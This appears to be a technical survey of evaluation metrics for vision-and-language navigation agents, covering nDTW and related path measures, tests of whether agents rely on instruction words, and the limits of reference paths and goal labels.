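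Their agent had already learned a good deal about following routes before this stage by imitating recorded walks from R2R and RxR. Whenever one of its own practice walks strayed too far from the recorded route, the researchers used the expert's walk for training instead. The instructions used in reinforcement learning also described turns, rooms and objects along a route. When an agent doesn't know where the goal is, following such a description is a good way to find it, so rewarding success can indirectly reward following the instructions.

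Hong and colleagues also tried a reward, given only for successful walks, that divided the length of the reference path by the distance walked. With the same algorithm on RxR-CE, this reward led to lower path fidelity than the plain success reward (an nDTW of 67.3% compared with 68.4%) and a lower success rate (67.7% compared with 71.0%). The most useful question is how much an nDTW reward changes nDTW on indirect routes compared with a success reward for the same agent, and neither this test nor Zhang and colleagues' answers it.

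### Closer walks or more arrivals?

Another way to make paths and instructions match is to change the instruction. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, let an agent stray during practice and then have a vision-language model write directions for the route it took. The agent trains on that route and its new directions as a correct example. The method limits the influence of bad descriptions by scoring how well the text matches the images. On RxR-CE, it raised the success rate of an existing agent, ETPNav, from 54.8% to 55.8% and its nDTW from 61.9% to 62.9%.

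A higher average nDTW can mean that agents keep closer to the described route, or only that more of them reach the goal. The average nDTW of the successful walks (SDTW divided by the success rate) helps to separate the two:

| Comparison | Dataset | Before, or goal-oriented | After, or path-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilharco and colleagues, nDTW reward | R2R | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Ilharco and colleagues, nDTW reward | R4R | 0.40 | 0.44 |
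| Zhu and colleagues, CLS reward for RCM | R4R | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Raychaudhuri and colleagues, steering to the path | R2R-CE | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| *ETP-R1*, nDTW and SDTW in the reward | RxR-CE | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Kim and colleagues, rewritten instructions | RxR-CE | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On R4R, both rewards brought successful walks closer to the reference path. Zhu and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence because they trained on CLS and measured the improvement with nDTW, a separate metric. However, their fidelity-oriented agent also succeeded less often, and may have succeeded only on the easier routes. In the continuous environments, the fidelity of successful walks hardly changed, so the higher scores came mostly from reaching the goal more often or from failed walks scoring better.

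Path fidelity also had less room to improve in those environments. Agents' successful walks on RxR-CE already match the reference path about as well as successful human walks on RxR do. On R4R, by contrast, a route may end close to where it began, so an agent can succeed while ignoring most of it, and even the fidelity-oriented agents' successful walks matched the route poorly.

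## Does a high score show that the agent used the words?

On the nine-point grid, agent B scored 1 on every path measure because it followed the described route exactly. A program that always walks clockwise around the edge of a room and stops at the third corner would have scored the same without receiving an instruction.

Path measures therefore give only indirect evidence that an agent used the description. The layout of a building can lead it along the described route, as when a corridor has only one exit, and so can habits from training. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) found in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* that about a third of the moves between viewpoints in RxR's training routes continue within 15 degrees of straight ahead.

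Researchers sometimes treat a path match as evidence of a capability anyway. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates an agent's planning error as 1 minus the nDTW between the route the agent plans and the route that a program with the full map chooses. An agent that ignores its instruction gets a low error whenever its plan happens to resemble the program's route.

Jain and colleagues shortened the instructions to test whether agents used the words. Other researchers have removed the text or the images entirely, or changed what the text asks for.

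### Agents that could not read or could not see

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, replaced the images, the instructions or both with zeros and trained the original R2R agent on what was left. They used two training methods. In one, the agent always moved along the recorded route. In the other, it followed its own choices and learned which action would have led back towards the goal. These are the success rates:

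| What the agent received | Unfamiliar buildings, trained on recorded routes | Unfamiliar buildings, trained on its own choices | Familiar buildings, trained on its own choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images and instructions | 19.6% | 21.8% | 38.6% |
| Instructions only | 22.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Random walker, for comparison | 16.3% | 16.3% | 15.9% |

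In unfamiliar buildings, the agent without instructions barely beat the random walker with one training method and did worse than it with the other. In the buildings it had trained in, it succeeded almost four fifths as often as the agent with instructions, probably because it had learned where routes there tend to go. Even the agent with neither input slightly beat the random walker in one setting. Thomason and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the routes, such as left turns rarely coming immediately after right turns.

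*Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) found that two better agents hardly needed the images. In unfamiliar buildings, Fried and colleagues' follower succeeded in 35.2% of episodes when trained without images and 29.0% when trained with them. The Self-Monitoring agent succeeded in 39.7% without images and 40.5% with them.

These blind agents did use some of the words, but not all of them. If an instruction is to turn left at the couch, and the navigation graph allows a left turn at only one viewpoint, the agent can take that turn without recognising a couch and still get a perfect score on any path measure.

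Training an agent without one of its inputs shows how well it can do on a dataset without that input, but not what an agent trained with all its inputs relies on. To test whether a trained agent relies on the words, researchers have to change the words they give it.

### Two instructions at the same fork

*NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a test built around forks in a route. Suppose an agent has gone through the kitchen and reached a landing. One instruction continues with a left turn into a bedroom, and the other continues up the stairs. An agent that uses the words should prefer the left turn more strongly when given the bedroom instruction than when given the stairs instruction.

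Sun and colleagues built such forks from pairs of recorded routes in R2R-CE and RxR-CE that share a stretch and then separate. Existing annotations link each part of an instruction to the part of the route it describes, so the researchers could cut both instructions at the fork and join the beginning of one to the end of the other. The shared stretch had to be long enough that the agent would reach the fork facing the same way on either route, because the meaning of "turn left" depends on which way the agent faces.

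A program moves the agent along the recorded route to the fork. The agent then has the same position, view and history under both instructions, which differ only in the text about the rest of the route. Sun and colleagues kept forks where the correct actions for the two branches differ within the first four actions. They got 3,252 test cases from 1,648 pairs of routes because an agent can reach a fork along either route of a pair.

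The simplest measure is how often the agent generates the same actions under both instructions. It should never do so, because the correct actions always differ.

Identical actions can still hide a change in preference, so Sun and colleagues also used the probabilities that the agent gives to each branch. Let $\ell(g \mid s)$ be the average log probability, per action token, of the correct actions for branch $g$ when the instruction names branch $s$. (An action token is the unit of output that stands for a move or turn.) The effect of asking for each branch is

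$$d_A = \ell(A \mid A) - \ell(A \mid B), \qquad d_B = \ell(B \mid B) - \ell(B \mid A).$$

An agent passes the two-way test at a fork if both numbers are positive, meaning that each branch becomes more likely when the instruction asks for it. Suppose an agent assigns a left turn a probability of 0.9 when told to go left and 0.8 when told to go right, and assigns the remaining probability to a right turn. If it always takes the more likely action, it turns left both times, but it still passes because the words shifted its preference in the right direction. A constant preference for left turns would not be enough to pass, because the formula compares the same actions under two instructions.

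Sun and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into movement commands. The success rates are the published ones for unfamiliar buildings in RxR-CE, and the last column converts the average of $d_A$ and $d_B$ into a percentage:

| Agent | Success rate | Same actions under both instructions | Passed the two-way test | Gain in probability per action token |
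| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 29.2% | 1% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 55% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 80.4% | 131% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 72.9% | 44% |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate but responds by far the least to the words. It also picks its actions partly at random, so some of the changes in its actions at forks may be due to chance. StreamVLN succeeds almost as often, but asking it for a branch more than doubles the probability it gives to each correct action token, on average.

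Sun and colleagues compare the two-way results with a chance level of 25%, which assumes that $d_A$ and $d_B$ are independent and each has an even chance of being positive. That assumption is doubtful. If an agent had only two actions, anything that made one more likely would make the other less likely. The two differences would then be both positive or both negative, and chance would be 50%. If one instruction made the agent more confident about both branches, one difference would be positive and the other negative, and the agent would never pass. Chance could therefore be from 0 to 50%. StreamVLN's 80.4% is well above that range, but Uni-NaVid's 29.2% may not be better than chance.

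Changing actions is also weaker evidence of following the instruction than it seems. In another comparison, Sun and colleagues changed the route the agent had already taken and the text describing it, but kept the remaining text and the correct actions the same. The agent should have repeated its actions, but StreamVLN did so in 51.4% of these cases, FutureNav in 27.7% and JanusVLN in 25.2%. JanusVLN repeated its actions more often (30.8%) at the forks, where it should have changed them, so many of its changes there may have had little to do with the instruction.

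StreamVLN's response depended on the choice at the fork and the length of the text. It gave the same actions in 26.7% of forks between a left and a right turn, compared with 37.2% of forks between going forward and turning left. It also responded less to the remaining instruction when the completed part was longer.

### How far the fork results go

Four actions cover at most about a metre with the usual steps of 0.25 m. Uni-NaVid might respond to the words only after a few more steps towards the stairs or the bedroom door, and this test would miss that. The agents also use steps and turns of different sizes, so four actions take some farther than others.

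The spliced instructions may be ambiguous or read oddly where the two parts meet. StreamVLN gave the correct actions a higher probability with original instructions than with spliced ones, and the gap was about twice as large on training routes as in unfamiliar buildings. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent may have overfitted to the original instructions. This matters because 2,367 of the 3,252 test cases come from training routes, while the success rates were measured in unfamiliar buildings.

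The study compares its results only with success rates, and the four agents' rates are within 5 points of each other. The comparison shows that an agent with a slightly higher success rate can respond much less to its instructions, but it doesn't establish how success rate and responsiveness to instructions are usually related.

Sun and colleagues argue that path measures have the same weakness, since an agent might match a path using only the images or its own history. This is plausible, but they report no path measure for the four agents. If Uni-NaVid had a much lower nDTW than StreamVLN, a path score would have revealed part of the problem.

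### Masked and reversed words

Earlier tests kept the whole episode and its recorded goal and changed selected words throughout the instruction. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, masked object words or direction words for nine trained agents. Masking also leaves an agent with less text, so they ran a control for each test in which they masked the same number of random words. These are the relative changes in success for three of the agents:

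| Agent and dataset | Object words masked | Same number of random words | Direction words masked | Same number of random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT, R2R | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| HAMT, RxR in English | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| ARC, Touchdown | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |

The indoor agents relied on both object words and direction words. ARC, which navigates city streets, almost always failed without direction words, but removing object words hurt it less than removing random words. The direction words included "stop", and ARC has a separate component for deciding when to stop, which may explain part of the 90% drop when direction words were removed.

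Zhu and colleagues then left the text unchanged and covered the objects it mentions in the images. Recurrent VLN-BERT's success fell by only 5%, compared with 3% when they covered random objects. Hiding the words for objects therefore hurt the agent far more than hiding the objects. The agent may, for example, use the word "table" to infer what kind of room to expect, even if it never finds the table.

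Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, swapped every "left" and "right" in R2R instructions. The goal stayed where it was, so an agent that followed the instructions should fail much more often. The success rate of Recurrent VLN-BERT, which chooses one move at a time, dropped from 62.8% to 46.7%. The success rate of VLN-BERT, which picks the best of up to 30 complete candidate paths, went from 55.9% to 56.1%. VLN-BERT apparently chose paths by matching nouns to things seen along the way, since masking the nouns lowered its success rate to 43.7%.

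Since the endpoint nearly always determines the path on R2R, VLN-BERT's path scores would probably have stayed about the same with every turn reversed.

VLN-BERT still succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with all the text masked. Some of this success may come from the list of candidate paths. If the program that proposed the paths used the instruction, as Fried and colleagues' follower did, the list already contained some information from the instruction.

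Hahn and colleagues tried to make VLN-BERT rely more on direction words. Adding 6,000 generated instructions with many turns and few objects made no real difference. Training the model to detect paths with their images in the wrong order, and to fill in missing spatial words, raised its success rate to 60.6%. Swapping "left" and "right" in the instructions then lowered that rate by 3.2 points, so the model used those words more than before, but still very little.

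Masking words in an instruction can show which kinds of words an agent depends on, which a path score can't. But a masked or reversed instruction may not describe any possible route, so there is often no correct action to compare with the agent's choice. A single wrong turn can also ruin a whole episode, and Yang and colleagues point out that this can distort estimates of how much the masked words matter.

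### One skill at a time

Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by testing only the next move. They took the agent HAMT partway along a recorded RxR route, cut the instruction at that point and added one short command. They then compared the probability of each possible move with and without the command. They used only places where the agent could obey the command but could also make other moves.

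Commanding HAMT to turn left and walk forward raised its probability of moving left by 38 points, and the equivalent command for right raised its probability of moving right by 44. A command to walk towards a nearby object raised the probability of moving towards it by only 7 points, although the object was visible and within 3 m. When HAMT moved, its errors resembled those of a simple program that tends to go straight ahead.

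HAMT's probability of stopping was about 65% when the shortened instruction had already ended, and fell to 37% when the object command was added. Some of the 7 points may therefore come from the agent moving at all rather than from recognising the object. Sun and colleagues' fork test has less of this problem because both of its instructions tell the agent to continue.

Of the three agents that Yang and colleagues compared, those that performed better on RxR also had better average scores on these commands. Between the weakest and strongest agents, the average probability of a correct move rose from 27% to 44% for turns, but only from 11% to 12% for objects.

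Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Nuances*, tested single skills with short, complete tasks, such as walking past a particular chair or going up to the next floor. They also reported the same agents' nDTW in R2R's unfamiliar validation buildings, which allows a direct comparison between a path measure and a test of language:

| Agent | nDTW on R2R | Turns | Landmarks | Rooms | Stairs |
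| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random agent | 24.2% | 36.8% | 30.2% | 57.5% | 11.8% |
| CLIP-ViL | 47.8% | 77.2% | 36.8% | 74.2% | 69.4% |
| HAMT | 66.4% | 79.6% | 36.1% | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| ScaleVLN | 74.8% | 72.9% | 29.9% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| NavGPT4v | 54.8% | 92.7% | 62.9% | 56.3% | 13.6% |
| People | not measured | 95.8% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 94.4% |

ScaleVLN had the highest nDTW of the agents tested but did no better with landmarks than the random agent. NavGPT4v, which uses the general-purpose model GPT-4 with images, was twice as good with landmarks but had a much lower nDTW. Wang and colleagues tested NavGPT4v on only about 130 examples to save money. ScaleVLN scored 27 points higher than CLIP-ViL on nDTW and was better with rooms and stairs, but it was worse with turns and landmarks.

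The short tasks differ from R2R's longer instructions, so unfamiliar wording could explain some failures. It is unlikely to explain ScaleVLN's result with landmarks, because ScaleVLN did well on equally short instructions about rooms and stairs. Over a third of R2R's instructions for unfamiliar validation buildings involve stairs, and most mention rooms, so an agent can get a high path score there with little ability to recognise objects.

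Wang and colleagues also paired left and right turns from the same starting view. Many agents did much worse when they had to get both turns correct. ScaleVLN's success rate was 18% higher for right turns than for left turns, which suggests that it sometimes chose a direction based on the view instead of the word. On an ordinary route, a correct turn made for this reason would look the same as one made by following the instruction.

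### Rewording an instruction

An agent should change its behaviour when an instruction asks for something different, but not when only the wording changes. Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) separate these two kinds of change in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*. They also alter the scene in ways that should or should not change the robot's behaviour.

In a simulation of a robot arm pushing blocks, researchers reversed the direction words in the instructions. The trained program's SPL fell well below its average, and in one test it kept pushing a block to the right after the instruction was changed to "left". The correct behaviour was known because the new instruction described a possible task. Sun and colleagues group this work with tests that leave the intended behaviour unchanged. That is true of the tests that reworded instructions, but reversing a direction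 changes what the program should do.

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests changes of wording. A language model rewrote the instructions in four styles, while each route and goal stayed the same. On RxR, friendly and novice styles lowered Uni-NaVid's success by 24 to 27%, and professional and formal styles lowered it by 31 to 36%. Capitalising important words made almost no difference. Masking half of the targeted words lowered success by 21%, and masking all of them left the agent's navigation close to random.

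A path score on the original instructions could not have revealed this sensitivity to style. But a high score for robustness to rewording would not show that an agent understands its instructions, because an agent that ignores the text behaves the same whatever the wording.

Jiang and colleagues found that changing the text could badly disrupt Uni-NaVid, while Sun and colleagues found that it hardly responded when the text named another branch. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a drop in success after rewording shows only that the text affects the agent, not that the agent follows the instructions. Uni-NaVid may need familiar wording to navigate well and still choose most of its turns from the images. The two studies also measured different things, since Jiang and colleagues followed whole episodes and Sun and colleagues followed only four actions.

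## When does a reference path mark good behaviour as wrong?

An agent can follow its instruction and still get a low path score, because a path measure compares its walk with one recorded route and most instructions fit many routes. If someone says "go through the kitchen to the bedroom" and the kitchen has an island in the middle, passing the island on either side follows the instruction, but the reference path passes it on only one side.

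The severity of the problem depends on why the agent left the reference path. It may have taken another route that fits the description equally well, made a detour to check a room or undo a mistake, or gone through the right rooms along a slightly different line.

### What each departure costs

An agent that takes another valid route can score as low as one that disobeys the instruction. Suppose the instruction on the nine-point grid is "Follow the wall to the opposite corner", and the reference path goes up the left side and across the top to (4,4). An agent goes along the bottom and up the right side. It also follows the wall, walks the same 8 m and stops exactly on the goal. The DTW distance between the two paths is 11.3 m, and the divisor is 5 × 3 = 15, so nDTW is exp(−11.3/15) = 0.47. Agent A also scored 0.47, with a route that ignored its instruction.

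An instruction with fewer details fits more routes. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026) tested how much an agent depends on route information by keeping only the last part of each instruction in 174 episodes. The target and the reference path stayed the same, although the shortened instructions no longer described most of that path. The paper warns that nDTW may rise or fall as a result, and that neither change shows that the agent followed some other specific route.

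The DTW distance a detour adds grows with roughly the square of the detour's length, because a longer detour adds more recorded points and takes the agent farther from the route. For example, suppose a straight 12 m corridor has a reference point every 2 m and a side corridor that branches off halfway. An agent that walks 6 m into the side corridor and comes back records five points there, which add 2 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 18 m to its DTW distance. A 10 m detour adds 50 m. For comparison, the table includes agents that enter the side corridor and wrongly stop at the end of their walk. All distances are along the floor.

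| What the agent did | DTW distance | nDTW | SDTW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went 6 m into the side corridor, came back and reached the goal | 18 m | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Went 6 m into the side corridor and stopped there | 24 m | 0.32 | 0 |
| Went 10 m into the side corridor, came back and reached the goal | 50 m | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Went 10 m into the side corridor and stopped there | 42 m | 0.14 | 0 |

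After a 10 m wrong turn, the agent that gives up gets a higher nDTW than the one that corrects itself. SDTW correctly ranks the agent that corrects itself higher, but that agent's score is only 0.09.

Taking a different line across the floor usually lowers the score much less. If every point of the agent's path is δ metres from its matched point on the reference path, nDTW reduces to exp(−δ/d_th). With the usual radius of d_th = 3 m, staying 0.5 m to one side gives 0.85, 1 m gives 0.72 and 2 m gives 0.51. In an ordinary house, an agent can seldom be 2 m off the line without entering another room or passing a piece of furniture on the other side.

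### Adding the endpoint, or adding more paths

In *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, a dataset of video game clips, a model predicts a whole sequence of movements from one image and an instruction. The paper reports navigation error as well as nDTW because, as its appendix explains, nDTW "penalizes an alternative route that reaches the same destination by a different path".

The two measures can rank models differently in practice. Of two general-purpose models in the paper's main comparison, InternVL3-8B has the better nDTW (63.4% against 60.0%), but Gemini-3.5 finishes closer to the goal, with an error of 54.7 units against 59.7.

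However, navigation error and nDTW together don't show whether a departure from the reference path was acceptable. An agent with a small navigation error and a low nDTW ended near the goal by a different route, which may have followed the instruction perfectly or been an erratic detour. The paper gives erratic detours as its reason for not reporting navigation error alone, but nDTW can't distinguish them from valid alternatives either.

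Another remedy is to record more than one correct path. In *NaviTrace* (2025), a model draws a route on a photograph, and the scoring program compares it with several ground-truth traces and uses the one that gives the lowest error. The score combines DTW with the distance from the goal and a penalty for crossing unsafe or irrelevant regions. DTW did better than two other measures of path similarity, and *NaviTrace* reports that the combined score aligns well with human preferences.

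On the grid, recording both ways round the room as reference paths would raise the obedient agent's score from 0.47 to 1. But the number of paths grows quickly. A route with three places where the agent may go either of two ways has eight valid versions, and someone has to judge whether each fits the instruction. Extra reference paths also do little for an agent that goes to check a room, because nobody records wrong turns.

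### The GPT-6-Astra evaluation

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, provide unusually detailed results on how successful walks differ from their reference paths. They tested OpenAI's general-purpose model on 100 R2R-CE episodes in ten buildings, without training it for navigation. The model received the instruction and could ask for a camera image whenever it wanted one, but it had no map, depth sensor or position. Each episode had a limit of 500 actions. The researchers ran every episode three times at a medium reasoning setting and three times at the highest one:

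| Reasoning setting | Success rate | Oracle success rate | SPL | nDTW | Navigation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 75.7% | 80.7% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 3.0 m |
| Highest | 81.3% | 83.7% | 71.5% | 74.0% | 2.9 m |

The model succeeded on 62 of the 100 tasks in all six runs and failed on 8 of them every time.

The 74.0% average nDTW combines walks with quite different scores. In the three runs at the highest setting, the model succeeded 244 times, and the median nDTW of its successful walks was between 90.3% and 91.0%. Yet 22 of those successful walks, or 9%, scored below 50%.

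In one of these episodes, the instruction led through a kitchen and a small living area to a bedroom on the left. The model reached a bedroom, checked its route against the instructed sequence, and decided that they did not match. It returned to the kitchen, crossed the living area, entered the bedroom on the left and stopped 0.7 m from the goal. Its nDTW was 27.5%. Its SPL of 41.2% means that it walked about 2.4 times the shortest distance. Going to the first bedroom was a mistake, and a path measure can reasonably penalize it. But nDTW also penalized the walk back, which the model made to follow its instruction.

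In the three runs, Dai and colleagues counted 44 walks in which the model reported a wrong route or trouble moving forward and then visibly changed what it was doing. Of these, 23 succeeded. The median nDTW of those successes ranged from 8.9% to 44.3% across the runs, so at least half of them in each run scored below 50%. At least 12 of the 22 successful walks that scored below 50% therefore involved a visible correction, though some of the corrections were only ways round an obstacle.

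The median nDTW of 90% is consistent with careful instruction following, but is weak evidence for it. The reference path in R2R-CE is nearly always close to the shortest one, so an agent that goes efficiently to the right place will usually get a high nDTW, whether or not it used the middle of the instruction. For the same reason, few of the successful runs with low scores are likely to be efficient alternative routes. Dai and colleagues plan to test the model on RxR-CE, whose indirect routes would give more evidence on both points.

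Carrying out an instruction may also require looking around. The model succeeded 95.2% of the time on 14 tasks where the target depended on order, such as the second room or the rightmost doorway, and 74.4% of the time on 13 tasks where it depended on a landmark. But nDTW was almost the same, at 75.9% and 73.9%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives 0.81 for the order tasks and 0.93 for the landmark tasks, so successful walks were less direct when order mattered. This may be because an agent has to find the first room before it can identify the second, although the groups are small and their layouts differ.

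*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines all 18 failures from one run of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 100 episodes. In 11 of them, the agent matched the instruction to the wrong door, hall or object, or missed the right one, and never undid its choice. The correct alternative had been in view in 14 of the 18 episodes, but the agent turned back in only 3, too late to help. A second copy of the model made these diagnoses from the logs and images, and no person checked them. Checking and turning back is the behaviour that nDTW penalizes most heavily, and if these diagnoses are right, it is also what this agent most often failed to do.

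### Scoring the steps of an instruction

A score can instead ask whether the agent completed each part of the instruction. Raychaudhuri and colleagues moved in this direction with waypoint accuracy (WA), the share of points on the reference path that the agent reaches within 0.5 m:

$$WA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_t d(r_k, p_t) \le 0.5\text{ m}\right].$$

Here $r_k$ is a reference point and $p_t$ is the agent's position at step $t$. The researchers linked the points to the text through an existing annotated version of R2R, which divides each instruction into an average of 3.1 sub-instructions and matches each one to a stretch of the path. For example, "Walk straight through the living room towards the stairs" covers points 1 to 4, and "Go to the right of the stairs towards the dining area" covers points 4 to 5. A reader can then see which sub-instruction the agent was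 carrying out when it went wrong.

Waypoint accuracy treats the three departures very differently from nDTW:

| Departure | nDTW | Waypoint accuracy at 0.5 m | Waypoint accuracy at 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The other way round the room | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 m into a side corridor and back | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 m to one side of a straight 10 m route | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |

An agent loses no points for any detour if it returns to the route. But the agent that walks 1 m to one side of the route reaches only the start and the goal, so it scores a third. An agent also loses points for taking an alternative route, because the score is based on the reference path rather than the words of the instruction.

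This sensitivity to the exact line appears in real episodes. In the living room example, an agent trained to head for the goal had a waypoint accuracy of 0.4 with a 0.5 m cutoff and 0.8 with a 1 m cutoff. It came within 1 m, but not 0.5 m, of two of the five points, and the instruction did not say where in the living room to walk. Its nDTW was 0.52. In another episode, the same agent's waypoint accuracy was again 0.4, but its nDTW was only 0.15. Across the unfamiliar validation buildings, this agent's waypoint accuracy averaged 41%, compared with 47% for the agent trained to return to the described path.

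Raychaudhuri and colleagues argue that waypoint accuracy is more intuitive than nDTW because it is the fraction of points an agent reached, but they did not test this claim against people's judgments. The points also don't match the sub-instructions one to one. A short sub-instruction, such as climbing the stairs, often covers several points, so it counts for more than one that covers a single point. In the living room example, the final sub-instruction is to wait by a leather chair. It maps only to point 5, which the previous sub-instruction already uses, so an agent that reached that point and kept walking would still get credit for waiting. The formula also ignores order, so an agent that walks a loop backwards scores 1.

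*SpatialMem* (2026) scores the steps themselves. Each step has a condition that a program can check, such as reaching or seeing a landmark or making a turn. The agent gets a score $c_t$ between 0 and 1 for step $t$, and each step has a weight $w_t$:

$$StepComp = \frac{\sum_t w_t c_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Suppose the steps are to go through the kitchen, pass the stairs and stop in the bedroom. An agent that takes the hallway door completes only the last step, so it scores 1/3 if all steps have equal weight. *SpatialMem* allows later steps to count for more, and with weights of 1, 2 and 3 the same shortcut scores 3/6. The agent may pass either side of the kitchen island, because the step only requires it to go through the kitchen. A step earns only partial credit if the agent reaches the landmark after extra walking, so an agent that goes to check a room is still penalised, but only in the step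 where it does so.

A step score can also measure what the agent attends to instead of where it goes. *SeqWalker* (2026) reports the share of navigation steps at which the agent selected the correct sub-instruction. This works only for agents that explicitly select sub-instructions, and an agent could select the right one and then carry it out badly.

### Asking a model to judge the path

A vision-language model can compare a path with the instruction directly, without any reference path. Rawal, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep Walk*, used this method to score routes drawn by three models in 2,472 computer-generated scenes, with nine instructions for each scene. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received the instruction, a view from above, an oblique view and the route drawn as a green line. It gave separate marks for starting in the right place, ending in the right place, avoiding obstacles and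 taking an efficient route. The researchers divided each mark by 5 and averaged the results:

| Mark for the route | Drawn by Qwen3-VL | Drawn by Gemini Robotics ER-1.5 | Drawn by GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Goal | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Obstacles | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Efficiency | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

A judge like this can accept either side of the kitchen island, but none of its four marks covers whether the agent followed the instructed route. An agent that took the hallway door to the bedroom could still get full marks. The efficiency mark goes down for "unnecessary detours", and the three models were prompted for the shortest valid path. The rubric therefore resembles SPL more than a measure of path fidelity, even though the judge can read the whole instruction. A rubric with a mark for each step of the instruction would come closer to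 measuring path fidelity.

GPT-5-mini was also one of the three models compared, and it ranked first on every measure. It may have been the best, or it may have favoured routes that resembled its own reasoning, and the study provides no way to tell which. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement with people, compare several judges or test how much prompt wording affects the scores. They also list scoring bias among the benchmark's limitations.

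The scoring shows some signs of other errors. The paper describes a scale from 1 to 5, but the judge's prompt allows 0. The judge presumably gave zeros, because on a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-VL's average of 0.20 for the goal would mean that every one of its routes got the lowest possible mark. All three models got high obstacle marks, but in the paper's example of an easy task, all three routes run through the furniture or too close to it. One example can't show that the judge is generally lenient about collisions, but a geometric check would catch them more reliably.

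### When the goal label is wrong

Reporting the endpoint alongside the path helps only if the endpoint is right. The clearest errors come from object searches, where an agent has to find, say, a television. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 general-purpose models on three such benchmarks and counted a stop as successful if it was within 1 m of a viewpoint that annotators had listed for the object. In one episode, the agent stopped in front of an unlabelled television, and the episode counted as a failure because the nearest labelled one was 11.3 m away. In another, the agent stopped beside a kitchen island with a labelled sink in view, but the accepted viewpoints were all on other sides of the island.

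Human volunteers had the same trouble. One person per benchmark did 100 searches with the same camera images and controls as the models:

| Benchmark | Stopped within 0.1 m of a listed viewpoint | Within 1 m | Within 1 m, or target in view | Volunteer's own assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HM3D v1 | 43% | 85% | 97% | over 95% |
| HM3D v2 | 55% | 89% | 93% | over 95% |
| MP3D | 29% | 71% | 85% | over 95% |

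The original evaluation program uses the 0.1 m limit. The MP3D volunteer failed 71 of 100 searches under that limit, but believed that almost all had succeeded.

To estimate how many of the agents' failures were of this sort, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether the target was visible in up to three final images from each of 953 rejected stops. It labelled the target visible in 699 stops, not visible in 129 and unsure in 125. Counting the visible targets as successes raised Opus 5.5's own score on MP3D from 69% to 88%. The judge was not given the name of the model that had made each stop, and its question was much narrower than the ones in *Sleep Walk*. But no person verified its answers, and the adjusted score is generous because a television seen from across a large room counts as found even if the agent never approached it.

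Route-following episodes have fewer labelling problems of this kind, since the instruction and the goal come from the same recorded walk. An agent can still fail by stopping just outside the success radius. In one of the 18 R2R-CE failures, Opus 5.5 followed the route to a bar counter and stopped about 1.5 m in front of it, 3.03 m from the goal. In another, it took the correct route and stopped just short of an open doorway, 3.26 m from the goal. Both episodes score zero on success rate and SDTW, though nDTW would give the agent credit for most of the route.

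*EmbodiedWorld-200K* has weaker goals. A program cut the game videos into segments wherever the player's movement turned more than 90 degrees away from its main direction, so a segment can end without the player arriving anywhere. For instructions that name only a destination, the researchers required an object detector to find exactly one matching object in both the first and the last image, and a model to confirm that it was the same object. They did not require this check for instructions that describe a movement. The endpoint in those samples is just where the movement stopped, and the navigation error measures how well a model reproduced the player's overall displacement.

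## Should the route or the purpose behind it count?

A person who says "go through the kitchen to the bedroom" may want the agent to take that route, or may only want it in the bedroom and have described the route they know. An agent that reaches the bedroom through the hallway door doesn't follow the instruction literally, but it may still do what the speaker wanted. It would score higher on goal success than on path fidelity, and no formula can determine which score is right, because that depends on why the speaker mentioned the kitchen.

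### Reasons to keep to the route

People often give directions without giving their reasons. Someone may send a robot the long way round because a floor is wet or a baby is asleep. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an unstated fact can matter. It places obstacles in 1,000 reconstructed scenes and labels routes for three kinds of robot, for blind or visually impaired people and for wheelchair users. A walking robot can go around a low barrier that is a serious risk for a blind person and completely blocks a wheelchair. A friend who directs a wheelchair user along the longer of two streets may not mention the barrier on the shorter one. A guide robot that took the shorter street instead would lead the user straight to the barrier.

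Jain and colleagues write that going straight to the goal could also be "literally deadly to the robot or agent". Their examples are games in which the instructions lead an agent around a trap or away from opponents, and search-and-rescue teams in which the shortest path could take a rolling robot into an area more likely to collapse.

People also know where to expect an agent that follows the route it was given. The speaker can move a chair out of its way, shut the dog in another room, or go and look for the agent if it doesn't arrive. All of this is harder when the agent chooses its own route, even if that route is better.

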